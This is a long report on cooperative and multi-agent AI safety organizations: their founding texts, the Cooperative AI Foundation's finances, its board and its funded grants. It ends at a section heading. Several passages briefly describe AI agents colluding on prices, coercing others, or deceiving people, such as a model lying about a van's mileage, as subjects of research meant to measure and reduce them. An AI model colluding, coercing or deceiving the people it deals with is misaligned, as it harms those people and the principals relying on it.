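# Organizations founded after 2020 for multi-agent and cooperative AI safety, and how they fared

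## Multi-agent AI safety and the bodies that took it up

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise from interaction among several AI systems, even when each behaves acceptably alone. It grew out of broader AI safety research, which was mostly about how to get one system to do what one person wanted, and it borrows heavily from game theory and the study of bargaining between states. A neighbouring field, Cooperative AI, is about building AI systems that can cooperate with people and each other, and can help people cooperate. Around 2020, three groups of researchers published long texts arguing for more work on interaction. Within about two years, supporters had founded two new organizations, while some older institutes and one large commercial laboratory built up their own work.

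### Two obedient agents

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Suppose that two florists in the same town, Ada and Bo, each hand a week's advertising to an AI agent. It is a slow week and both shops expect to lose money. Each agent can bid low or high for the top place in local search results. If both bid low, they share the place and each shop loses £100. If both bid high, they still share it but pay more, and each loses £200. If only one bids high, that shop takes all the customers and breaks even, while the other loses £300. In hundreds of pounds, with Ada's result first:

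| | Bo's agent bids low | Bo's agent bids high |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent bids low | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Ada's agent bids high | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the same numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which self-interest leads both players to a result they dislike.

Each florist tells their agent to lose as little as possible. Ada's agent calculates that if Bo's agent bids low, Ada will lose nothing by bidding high and £100 by bidding low. If Bo's agent bids high, she will lose £200 by bidding high and £300 by bidding low. Ada's agent therefore bids high, and Bo's agent does the same for the same reason. Both shops lose £200 when both could have lost £100. Neither agent misread its orders or calculated badly. An inspector could test Ada's agent alone against any opponent and find that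 it made the best available bid for Ada every time.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this kind of case in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They separate failures of control, in which an agent does not act as its principal would want, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents do badly together. An agent's alignment score runs from 0 (its preferences are the opposite of its principal's) to 1 (they are identical). Its capability score is the share of the attainable payoff that it gets, given what the others do. Each florist's agent scores 1 on both measures.

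The remaining loss is in the florists' average result. The agents deliver −2, although the best achievable average is −1. Sourbut and colleagues call this difference the principals' welfare regret. The average would be 0 if every florist could have their favourite outcome at once, but the gap between −1 and 0 comes from a conflict of interest that no amount of skill can remove. Sourbut and colleagues also show that the regret can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is under perfect control and the game has only one equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone). Their simple model has exactly one agent per principal and leaves all the decisions to the agents.

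Researchers draw this line in different places. In economics and law, a principal-agent problem is the risk that someone with delegated authority will not serve the person who delegated it (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the idea to groups of AI systems and traces their coordination problems to hidden information and misaligned goals. That explanation may well fit many real failures, but it does not fit the florists' agents, which withhold no information from their owners and have no goals their owners don't share.

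The florists' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes theirs a mixed-motive setting. It is also a multi-principal one, because different agents answer to different principals. (The word has another use: *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to a single agent on which a developer, an operator and a user all have a claim.)

More cooperation between agents does not always solve the problem. If the two agents agreed to bid low, the florists would gain, but the search company would have some reason to complain of bid-rigging. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report with Lewis Hammond as first author, lists collusion as a type of failure alongside conflict and miscoordination. One of its case studies is algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations.

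### Three founding texts

The earliest text came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose stated aim is to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a very large scale. In a December 2019 preface, the group named strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, as possibly among the largest sources of expected suffering. Jesse Clifton's agenda followed in January 2020. It called for research to prevent failures of cooperation among actors with transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton began from the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war: they cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement, they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton put little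 weight on indivisible stakes because two countries that trust a simulator can let a simulated war decide who gets the prize, and so avoid the losses of a real one. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to each country, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side loses 2 by fighting. War is then worth 4 to the stronger country and 2 to the weaker, while a simulated war with the same odds is worth 6 and 4. That leaves commitment and private information as the hard problems, and Clifton gave each a part of the agenda, alongside parts on governance, machine-learning systems, humans who supervise AI and the theory of rational choice. Clifton also saw a danger in better commitment, since two parties may each rush to bind themselves to a threat before the other does.

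*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses human extinction and describes twenty-nine directions for technical research, unranked and grouped by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger at the Mila institute in Montreal. They wrote that most research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with one person delegating to one system, an arrangement they did not expect to last. Once anybody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will try to build the same thing. They gave an optimist's case that people would coordinate by ordinary means, without technical work in advance, as governments did when they signed the Montreal Protocol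 fourteen years after the discovery that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. For the pessimist's case, they cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms caused together. They did not predict which case would prove right, but asked researchers to work out in technical detail how many people could safely delegate to many systems before the world needed the answer.

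*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the broadest and most hopeful of the texts, appeared in December 2020. It was written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and seven of its eight authors had a DeepMind affiliation. The paper defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to work on the social intelligence of groups as well as the intelligence of single systems, which they said involves understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. One of their two extended examples is about traffic. A driver may make room for a car trying to cross several lanes, but only if that car will move on rather than stay in front, so a self-driving car needs a way to make its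 promise believable. They expected much of the research to study agents with purely common interests, and asked for work on mixed motives as well. They also asked for training environments in which cooperation is difficult, learnable and measurable. A testbed is a simulated environment of this kind, often a game, in which researchers measure how AI agents behave. Researchers commonly train agents in testbeds through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. The paper ends with the downsides, chiefly that a group that cooperates well can shut others out, and that some of the skills of cooperation are close to those of coercion.

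In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk cited the other two texts as work with motives other than s-risk, and argued that more cooperative AI systems would be valuable to anyone who wanted to shape the long-run future. This agreement rests on an assumption that a critic could reject, that many powerful systems will exist at once under different control. Clifton conceded that a single dominant actor would lower the chance of conflict, at least once it had achieved dominance, though he doubted that the matter was so simple. A programme to build cooperative abilities might also do harm, because the abilities that let an agent keep a bargain can let it carry out a threat. In response, the Cooperative AI Foundation seeks to fund research that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities useful for deception or manipulation. Whether researchers can tell these apart in advance is an open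 question, and much of the case for the field depends on it.

### The five bodies

Two organizations date from after 2020:

- 2021: the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that registered as a company in the United Kingdom that year. It funds research and organizes events, with a $15 million commitment from the donor Macroscopic Ventures behind it.
- 2022: Encultured AI, which Critch and Nick Hay announced that year. It is a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose in its charter, and LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* gives its main strategy as a platform for AI safety experiments.

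The other three are older:

- 2010: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.
- 2013: the Center on Long-Term Risk, to go by the earliest of its published reviews and budgets. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation and became an independent UK charity only at the end of 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page. Its legal form is therefore as young as the Cooperative AI Foundation's, but its work is not.
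- 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley.

The same people hold roles at several of these organizations. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Dafoe, Clifton and DeepMind's Thore Graepel as trustees, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson as advisers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors, five of whom are trustees or advisers there. Clifton is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds the Center on Long-Term Risk. Citations and praise among these organizations are therefore weak evidence of what outsiders think.

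### How to compare them

Five measures apply to all of these bodies: money received, money spent, staff, output, and whether the body still pursues its original aim. None of them measures safety. Money received reflects what donors or investors hoped for before there were results. Money spent is harder to interpret when a body makes grants, because its awards (the grants it has decided on) can differ in any one year from its disbursals (the grant spending reported in its accounts). For example, a foundation may award a £200,000 grant in December and report the spending in the next year's accounts, so adding the two figures would count the money twice. Staff numbers can hide part-time posts and short contracts.

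Output means papers, software, testbeds, contests and similar products. It differs from field-building, which enlarges a research field through fellowships, schools, events or curricula but does not itself produce findings. A successful year of field-building can produce very few publications, and the resulting papers may appear years later under a university's name.

Describing what happened to a body's aim takes finer distinctions than "kept" or "dropped". A change of course is a public change in a body's main work, and a hypothetical institute can illustrate the forms it takes. The institute's founders want to stop AI purchasing agents from colluding on prices. It trains small agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated market and runs a summer school on the side.

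- Change of aim: the institute announces that it will now study whether a single chatbot tells its users the truth. Price collusion is no longer its business.
- Change of method: the institute still works on collusion but replaces its trained agents with language-model agents, which are large language models set up to take actions over many steps and not only to answer questions.
- Change of emphasis: the research and the summer school both continue, but most of the budget moves from the research to the school.

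The distinctions between these kinds of change are not sharp. If the institute keeps cutting its research until only the school remains, it will have changed its aim, whether or not anybody announced it. A change of method is the weakest sign of trouble, since anyone who began with small game-playing agents in 2020 had good reason to reconsider once language models could act.

Financial records for these organizations are very uneven. A UK charity files yearly accounts that anyone can read, and an auditor must check them if its income is above a certain level. A private company such as Encultured AI need not publish accounts. A team inside Google DeepMind has no separate accounts, and a university centre's finances are largely part of the university's. The lack of an income figure for Encultured AI therefore doesn't mean its income was low, and DeepMind's long list of papers doesn't show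 what they cost to produce.

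## What the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts show about money, staff and board

In May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which did not yet exist. An early web page for the foundation described it as "forthcoming" and named five prospective trustees. The company was formed on 30 June 2021. It registered as a charity in England and Wales on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* page.

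The donor has changed its name twice. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had around $200 million in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Foundation's accounts for 2023 and 2024 therefore list the same donor under different names.

### From $15 million to $11.4 million

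The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures as that year's share of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. It does not mention $15 million. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million, with £1,948,409 of it for 2023. These are almost certainly the same commitment, stated in dollars in one report and pounds in the other. At about $1.27 to the pound, $11.4 million is £8.95 million, and the $3.0 million for 2024 is the £2.36 million that the accounts show as income from grants.

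That leaves $3.6 million of the original gift unexplained, and the trustees don't say when the four years began. If they run from 2023 to 2026, most of the $3.6 million could be the £2.42 million in grants (about $2.9 million at the time) that the Foundation recorded for the second half of 2022. If they run from 2022 to 2025, that money is already part of the $11.4 million, and the other $3.6 million either had yet to come or went somewhere else. The payments fit both periods. The first leaves about $3.0 million for each of 2025 and 2026, and the second leaves about $3.1 million for 2025, so even the 2025 income figure would not show which is right.

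In either case, the Foundation recorded a little over $8 million in grants between July 2022 and the end of 2024, more than half of the original commitment. Its website still listed the commitment as $15 million in May 2026, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the donor has cut it.

The Foundation has apparently filed its accounts for 2025. *Cooperative AI Foundation*, an entry on a company-data website, dates the last accounts filed to 31 December 2025 but gives no figures from them. The register data in OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* ended with 2024 as of May 2026.

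### Income, spending and staff

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page gives income and spending for three periods, and the two sets of accounts give more detail. The first period, which the register labels only by its closing date, 31 December 2022, covers just six months.

| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,423,943 | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
| Spending | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
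| Grant disbursals | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Grants as a share of spending | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Staff costs | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Events | £1,622 | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Cash at the end | £201,436 | £3,605,905 | £3,964,133 |
| Reserves at the end | £2,459,138 | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |

The accountancy firm Griffin audited the accounts for 2023 and 2024 and gave the opinion that they show a "true and fair view" of the Foundation's finances, the standard wording for accounts without material errors. The opinion covers the income, spending and headcount, but not the trustees' report at the front, which contains the $11.4 million commitment, the attendance figures and the list of achievements. Griffin read that report only to look for serious inconsistencies with the accounts or with what it had learned in the audit,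 and had none to report.

The accounts show that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) spent £1,028,238 on grants in 2024, but not whether the research was worth it. The trustees don't claim to know either. They wrote in the 2024 report that they were mainly assessing whether they had carried out their plans well, since most of the effects they hope for will take years. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli, the Foundation's associate director for research and grants, made the same point about its first review of its own impact. Many of the projects it had funded were unfinished, so the review mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. That was a fair answer in March 2025, but it will become less convincing as the first projects end.

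The Foundation counts a grant as spending when it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions that the recipient has yet to meet. The "disbursals" in its accounts may therefore include money still in the bank at the end of the year. In 2023 its awards and disbursals were exactly equal. In 2024 it awarded £657,000 in new research grants but reported disbursals of £1,028,238. A new fellowship for PhD students, at £278,142, makes up three-quarters of the difference.

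Grants fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, while spending on events rose by 69% and staff costs more than doubled. As a result, grants fell from 77% to 59% of total spending. The Foundation had not planned this apparent shift from funding research towards field-building. At the end of 2023, the trustees expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research in the following year. If they had committed the full amount and all other costs had been the same, grants would have made up 69% of spending in 2024. A little under half of the fall in grants' share therefore comes from growth in the Foundation's own activities, and the rest comes from grants that it hoped to make but didn't.

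Exchange rates also affect the comparison, because the donor's promise is in dollars and the accounts are in pounds. The Foundation lost £75,637 on currency in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. Its support costs (accountancy, insurance, travel and so on) fell from £178,909 to £19,806, mainly because of this currency swing and partly because its legal fees almost disappeared, so the fall doesn't show a ninefold gain in efficiency.

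Staff costs more than doubled, from £165,473 in 2023 to £381,545 in 2024, although the average headcount rose only from five to six. This was partly because a managing director started in November 2023, so the Foundation paid that salary for at most two months of 2023 and for all of 2024. Employer pension contributions rose from £8,006 to £44,281. One employee earned between £90,001 and £100,000 in 2024, whereas nobody had earned more than £60,000 the year before. No trustee took any pay.

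The team has probably grown since then, though a list of names isn't strictly comparable with an average number of employees. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed eleven people on its website in May 2026, including a communications officer and three research analysts. The trustees had said in their 2024 report that they would recruit for such posts. If all eleven are employees and cost as much as the average employee did in 2024 (about £64,000), the Foundation now spends around £700,000 a year on staff.

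### Why the reserves are so large

At the end of 2024 the Foundation had reserves of £2.72 million, about eighteen times the minimum set by its policy. The policy is to hold at least three months of general operating costs, which the trustees put at about £150,000. The trustees described the balance as "way in excess" of the policy, as they had a year earlier.

The multiple is high partly because the trustees set a low minimum. The minimum leaves out grants, which are the largest cost. In the 2023 accounts the trustees put three months of operating costs at £25,000, although staff alone cost about £41,000 a quarter that year. Total spending is a better measure. At the 2024 rate, £2.72 million would last about nineteen months, which is comfortable but not excessive for a charity with one donor.

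The Foundation held £3.96 million in cash but owed £1.29 million, probably mostly for grants it had promised but not yet paid. Its reserves are what remained after those debts. They were all unrestricted, meaning the trustees could spend them on any of the charity's purposes, and the trustees had not set any aside for a particular use.

Most of the balance dates from the second half of 2022, when the Foundation had £2.42 million of income and spent almost nothing. That surplus equals 86% of its reserves two years later. At the end of 2022, the Foundation had only £201,436 in cash, with another £2.26 million on its books as prepayments and accrued income (income earned but not yet received). The money arrived during 2023, along with that year's payment. The Foundation has stayed roughly one annual donation ahead of its spending ever since, more because of when the donor paid than because it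 was cautious or slow to spend.

Slow grantmaking explains most of the Foundation's £636,000 surplus in 2024. It spent £542,000 less on grants than the £1.57 million ceiling; at the ceiling, the surplus would have been about £95,000. Just over 350 applicants sought research grants that year. The Foundation funded three and asked two more to revise their proposals. The trustees had warned that total grant spending would depend on "the availability of high quality proposals", and rejecting weak ones is reasonable. Still, a success rate below 1% suggests high standards but also a poorly targeted call for proposals. The Foundation seems to have agreed. For 2025 it described the scope of its grants more precisely, asked only the best applicants for a full proposal and opened a separate track for early-career researchers. It said it wanted to fund more projects as a result.

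The reserves were arguably prudent, since a charity with a single donor needs a cushion and one whose income is in dollars needs some protection against the exchange rate. However, the Foundation kept all its reserves in cash and used no interest-bearing accounts, which suggests it hadn't thought hard about why it was holding so much money. At 4% a year, £3.6 million would have earned £144,000, nearly as much as its minimum reserve.

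### Trustees and managers

The five founding trustees were Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, who became chair; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Ruairi Donnelly. *AI safety funder bulletin* names Donnelly as one of the four founders of the nonprofit that is now Macroscopic Ventures, so one of the donor's founders was on the board from the start.

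The same five people were still the whole board at the end of 2024. The trustees had planned to recruit new members that year but did not manage it until the next, when most of the changes came within a few months:

- 1 March 2025: Amodei resigned.
- 15 May 2025: Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. Dafoe stayed on as a trustee.
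- 6 June 2025: Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton joined.
- 2 October 2025: Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined.

Neither the accounts nor the register gives a reason for the resignations. Donnelly and Clifton changed places on the same day, and Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures. This looks like a board seat for the donor passing from one person to another, although the Foundation has not described it that way.

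It is unclear whether Horvitz is still a trustee. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page listed him in January 2026. In May, the Foundation's website still listed him, but OpenCharities did not. If he has left, the five remaining board members are Hadfield, Tang, two people who work at Google DeepMind and one who works for the donor.

The trustees now decide more of the grants themselves, so who sits on the board matters more than it did. Managers could approve any grant below £200,000 according to the 2023 accounts, but only grants below £50,000 according to the 2024 accounts. Of the nine recipients in 2023, three received more than £200,000 and eight received more than £50,000. A committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations, but under the new limit the board makes the final decision on nearly all of the research money.

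The Foundation's chief operating officer left in May 2023. Its acting executive director, Lewis Hammond, became research director, and David Norman arrived that November as managing director. Hammond and Norman led the staff jointly. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the Foundation's first chief executive in October.

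Goebelbecker comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she spent two years on strategy and delivery while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. She had earlier helped launch a cybersecurity programme worth more than $100 million for New York City, and she co-founded a nonprofit that brings people into social-impact work. She has degrees in public policy and business, and her background is in building organizations rather than in AI research. Her appointment fits Hadfield's comment in the announcement that the Foundation should now "accelerate and scale its efforts". Hadfield mentioned Hammond as research director, but the announcement does not mention Norman, whose job probably overlaps most with a chief executive's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* had no other staff appointments up to 9 September.

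### Dependence on Macroscopic Ventures

The Foundation has had almost no other income. In 2023 the donor's payment made up 99% of its income. In 2024 grants came to £2,360,012, which matches the $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures. Everything else came to £8,165, mostly event funding.

Because one donor promised it several years' money, the Foundation could hire staff and plan fellowships without spending its first years on fundraising. The donor also seems well able to keep paying. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so $3 million would be about a tenth of its annual giving. In its own profile, Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the donor puts its grants and investments at up to $100 million a year and expects them to grow. Neither figure has been audited as the Foundation's accounts have, but both suggest that the danger is a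 change in the donor's priorities rather than a shortage of money.

Macroscopic Ventures lists cooperative AI among its priorities, alongside the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and animal welfare. It can also support the field without the Foundation. In September 2021, four months after its original promise, it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. If it switched to funding the field this way, the Foundation would have to rely on its reserves. Those reserves, £2.72 million, would last about sixteen months with eleven staff at the 2024 average cost and grants and other spending at 2024 levels.

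A donor with someone on the board can also influence what the charity funds, even if it never threatens to stop giving. The accounts for both years report no related-party transactions, meaning dealings with people or organizations that have certain close ties to those in charge. However, a donor may have a good deal of influence without meeting the technical definition of a related party. The Foundation told the regulator that it has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, but this doesn't show how well the policy works.

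The Foundation's ties to Anthropic are another possible conflict of interest. Macroscopic Ventures invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and Amodei, who runs the company, was a trustee of the Foundation until March 2025. For almost four years, the board included a founder of the donor and the head of a company in which the donor had invested, while the Foundation paid for research on the kind of AI systems that the company makes. This does not show that either man influenced a grant, but the Foundation could make a stronger claim to independence if it had other donors. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, brings other funders' money to researchers, but it does not show that anyone besides Macroscopic Ventures pays for the Foundation's own staff.

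## What the Foundation's grants and fellowships paid for

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published summaries of seventeen research grants, worth about $3.7 million in total (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025). Most of the money went to university researchers in the United States, for projects of one to three years.

### The grants by subject and size

The subject labels below are rough, because several projects would fit under two of them.

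| Subject | Researchers | Institution | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Language models | Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 |
| Language models | Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 |
| People and AI | Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 |
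| People and AI | Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–2025 |
| People and AI | Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–2027 |
| Learning agents | Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 |
| Learning agents | Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Learning agents | Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 |
| Learning agents | Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 |
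| Learning agents | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | 2023–2024 |
| Learning agents | Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | 2023 |
| Game theory | Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |
| Game theory | Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–2025 |
| Harmful goals and coercion | Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 |
| Harmful goals and coercion | Sophia Hatz | Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | 2025–2026 |
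| Harmful goals and coercion | (none named) | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | 2025 |

Khan's grant, the smallest, paid for work on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what other agents learn. Suppose the two florists' agents bid against each other every week. Ada's agent starts low and then copies whatever Bo's agent did the week before, while Bo's agent learns by trial and error. If Bo's agent always bids high, Bo loses nothing in the first week and £200 every week after that. He loses an average of £150 a week if it alternates between high and low, and £100 a week if it always bids low. Bo's agent therefore learns to bid low, although nobody told it to cooperate. Khan tested existing methods of this kind on new learners and in more complex games. The Oxford grant supported related research on agents that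 take into account how others learn and may try to influence it.

The grants on people and AI are less obviously about safety. Gerstenberg and Sadigh study how people judge what happens when simulated agents help or hinder each other. Doshi-Velez is developing an assistant for negotiators in humanitarian crises and plans to test it with front-line negotiators. Procaccia asks how one AI system should serve a group whose members want different things. One of his project's two methods multiplies the members' utilities (numbers for how much each person values an outcome) instead of adding them. Suppose one policy is worth 9 to Ada and 1 to Bo, and another is worth 4 to Ada and 5 to Bo. The totals are 10 and 9, which favours the first policy, but the products are 9 and 20, which favours the second. If Bo's values were recorded on a scale ten times as large, the totals would become 19 and 54, reversing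 the order, while the products would become 90 and 200 and still favour the second policy. Multiplication therefore avoids having to decide whether Bo's preferences are stronger than Ada's.

The first listed grant for work on language models went to Jaques and Levine in 2023 and made up about a fifth of the grant spending in that year's accounts. The Foundation apparently made three research grants in 2024, to Wellman, Kleiman-Weiner and Doshi-Velez, and all three projects use language models as well as reinforcement learning. The questions about bargaining and mixed motives stayed much the same despite the change of method. In 2025 the Foundation also began to fund specialists in peace and conflict. Hatz is working on ways to measure an AI system's ability to coerce, and the Stockholm institute is studying how interacting agents could affect international security.

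### How the list fits the accounts

Two of the grants date from 2021, but the charity register's figures begin in July 2022 and include only £12,750 of grants for the rest of that year. The missing money is in the Foundation's first accounting year, which ended on 30 June 2022, before it registered as a charity. The accounts of the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) show that it spent £241,779 on grants to institutions in that first year. If this includes all of Oxford's £166,370, about £75,000 remains (roughly $100,000 at the time), which was probably the first instalment for Carnegie Mellon. The Foundation recorded another £308,855 (about $393,000) for Carnegie Mellon in 2023, which brings the total close to the promised $500,000.

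The Foundation recorded all of Stanford's $500,000 grant in 2023, although the grant runs from 2024 to 2025. It did the same with the Harvard grants to Procaccia and to Gerstgrasser and Parkes. Together these grants make up £685,853, or 38% of 2023 grant spending, which partly explains why grant spending fell so much in 2024. The research itself was spread more evenly over the years than the recorded spending.

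The published list and the accounts disagree on one grant for 2023. The list gives Halpern's grant as $123,682, but the accounts record £194,277 for Cornell. At the exchange rate the Foundation used for Stanford, the accounts' figure is exactly twice the published one. The list may show only one year's funding for a two-year project, or the Foundation may have entered the grant twice. The first seems more likely, but the Foundation has not explained the difference.

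The other puzzle is the gap between research awards and disbursals in 2024. PhD fellowships account for most of it, but the Cooperative AI Foundation also made some smaller payments:

- £54,544 to MATS, a programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors
- £14,533 to PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that applies ideas from other sciences to AI
- £2,201 for a contest platform and conference travel

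That leaves £678,818 for Michigan, Washington and Harvard, about £22,000 more than the £657,000 awarded. The remaining £22,000 is probably due to a difference in exchange rates. The three sums match the dollar grants to Wellman, Kleiman-Weiner and Doshi-Velez, which total $854,705, at about $1.26 to the pound. At $1.30, about the rate in the autumn of 2024, the same grants come to £657,000.

### Three grants from proposal to result

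The Foundation's summaries of its grants to Conitzer, Kleiman-Weiner, and Jaques and Levine describe aims and methods but include no measured results. Readers can still judge from them what the money was for and, to some extent, how much of the work depended on it.

Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) tries to develop a theory of games that suits advanced AI agents, and to use it to make them cooperate. Ordinary game theory was designed with people and firms in mind. In *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Conitzer argues that engineers can build AI agents that are fundamentally unlike human players, and that this may avoid some of the bad outcomes in new ways. Suppose the two florists' agents are identical copies of one program and each knows this. Both will make the same decision, so either both bid low or both bid high. An agent that reasons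 this way will bid low and save its owner £100. Many theorists would object that the other agent's choice is already fixed and that bidding high is still better whatever that choice is. Conitzer accepts that researchers' intuitions about decisions, and even about how to form beliefs, become less reliable for such agents. The lab builds on earlier work in philosophy and game theory, and also runs workshops, seminars and a visitor programme.

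The Foundation can take only limited credit for the lab, which would probably have opened without it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the $500,000 was the Foundation's first major grant, and the Foundation's own donor was to give the lab another $3 million directly. The Foundation therefore provided a seventh of the $3.5 million, all of which came from that donor. Apart from research, the lab's most visible product is the people it has trained. Two of its doctoral students, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, were in the first group of Foundation fellows, and another fellow in that group had been a visiting scholar at the lab.

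Kleiman-Weiner's project studies which norms of cooperation emerge among self-interested AI agents, and when and how. Much of it concerns GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which language-model agents share a resource that they can use up. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If one takes 15 tonnes while the others take 10, that agent gains an extra 5 tonnes at once, but the lake recovers only to 90. If all five take 15, it recovers only to 50, and a catch of 10 tonnes each the next month empties it. No single agent can save the lake by restraint, so they need a shared rule about how much to take and a way to keep to it. The project examines how far communication helps them develop and maintain such a rule.

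The grant runs until 2026. GovSim already had a name when the Foundation summarized the project in December 2024, within the grant's first year, so some of the work may well have started before the money arrived. The Foundation has since held a seminar on GovSim and a second simulation, SanctSim. It also gave $34,147 for two MATS scholars supervised by Kleiman-Weiner, according to the Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025). Jinyeop Song worked on a measure of how much power a language-model agent acquires, and Zora Che studied how well models can judge the limits of their own and other models' knowledge.

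Jaques and Levine set out to find what abilities and tendencies language models have when they need to cooperate. They planned a benchmark, or standard set of tests, in which models talk with people, to measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model another agent. Measuring these separately can show how a model got its result. Suppose a model selling a used van for its owner gets £500 more than another model would have. It may have found out that the buyer needed the van quickly, or it may have lied about the mileage. A test that recorded only the price would give the same high mark in either case. The researchers also hoped that understanding these abilities better would help defend against models that deceive or coerce people.

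Each of the two universities received half of the $450,000. The best clue to what the grant produced is the work of Marwa Abdulhai, a doctoral student of Levine's who became a Foundation fellow in 2025. Abdulhai's research covers topics close to the grant's listed aims, including benchmarks for language models, ways to reduce deception by AI systems, and the morality of language models. This suggests that the laboratory did pursue the programme, but not that the grant paid for any particular paper, because an active laboratory usually has several funders.

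Barfuss's project at Bonn shows why it is hard to credit results to a grant. By the end of 2024, the project had a paper called *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*. The grant may have paid for much of the paper, but the idea was older, since Barfuss had given a Foundation seminar with the same title in May 2022, before the grant began. Credit is easiest to assign at Oxford, where the Foundation paid for Foerster's new laboratory to hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. By 2025 he was helping to supervise two of the Foundation's own fellows, so his salary seems to have had a more traceable effect than some much larger grants.

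### Why so few proposals succeeded in 2024

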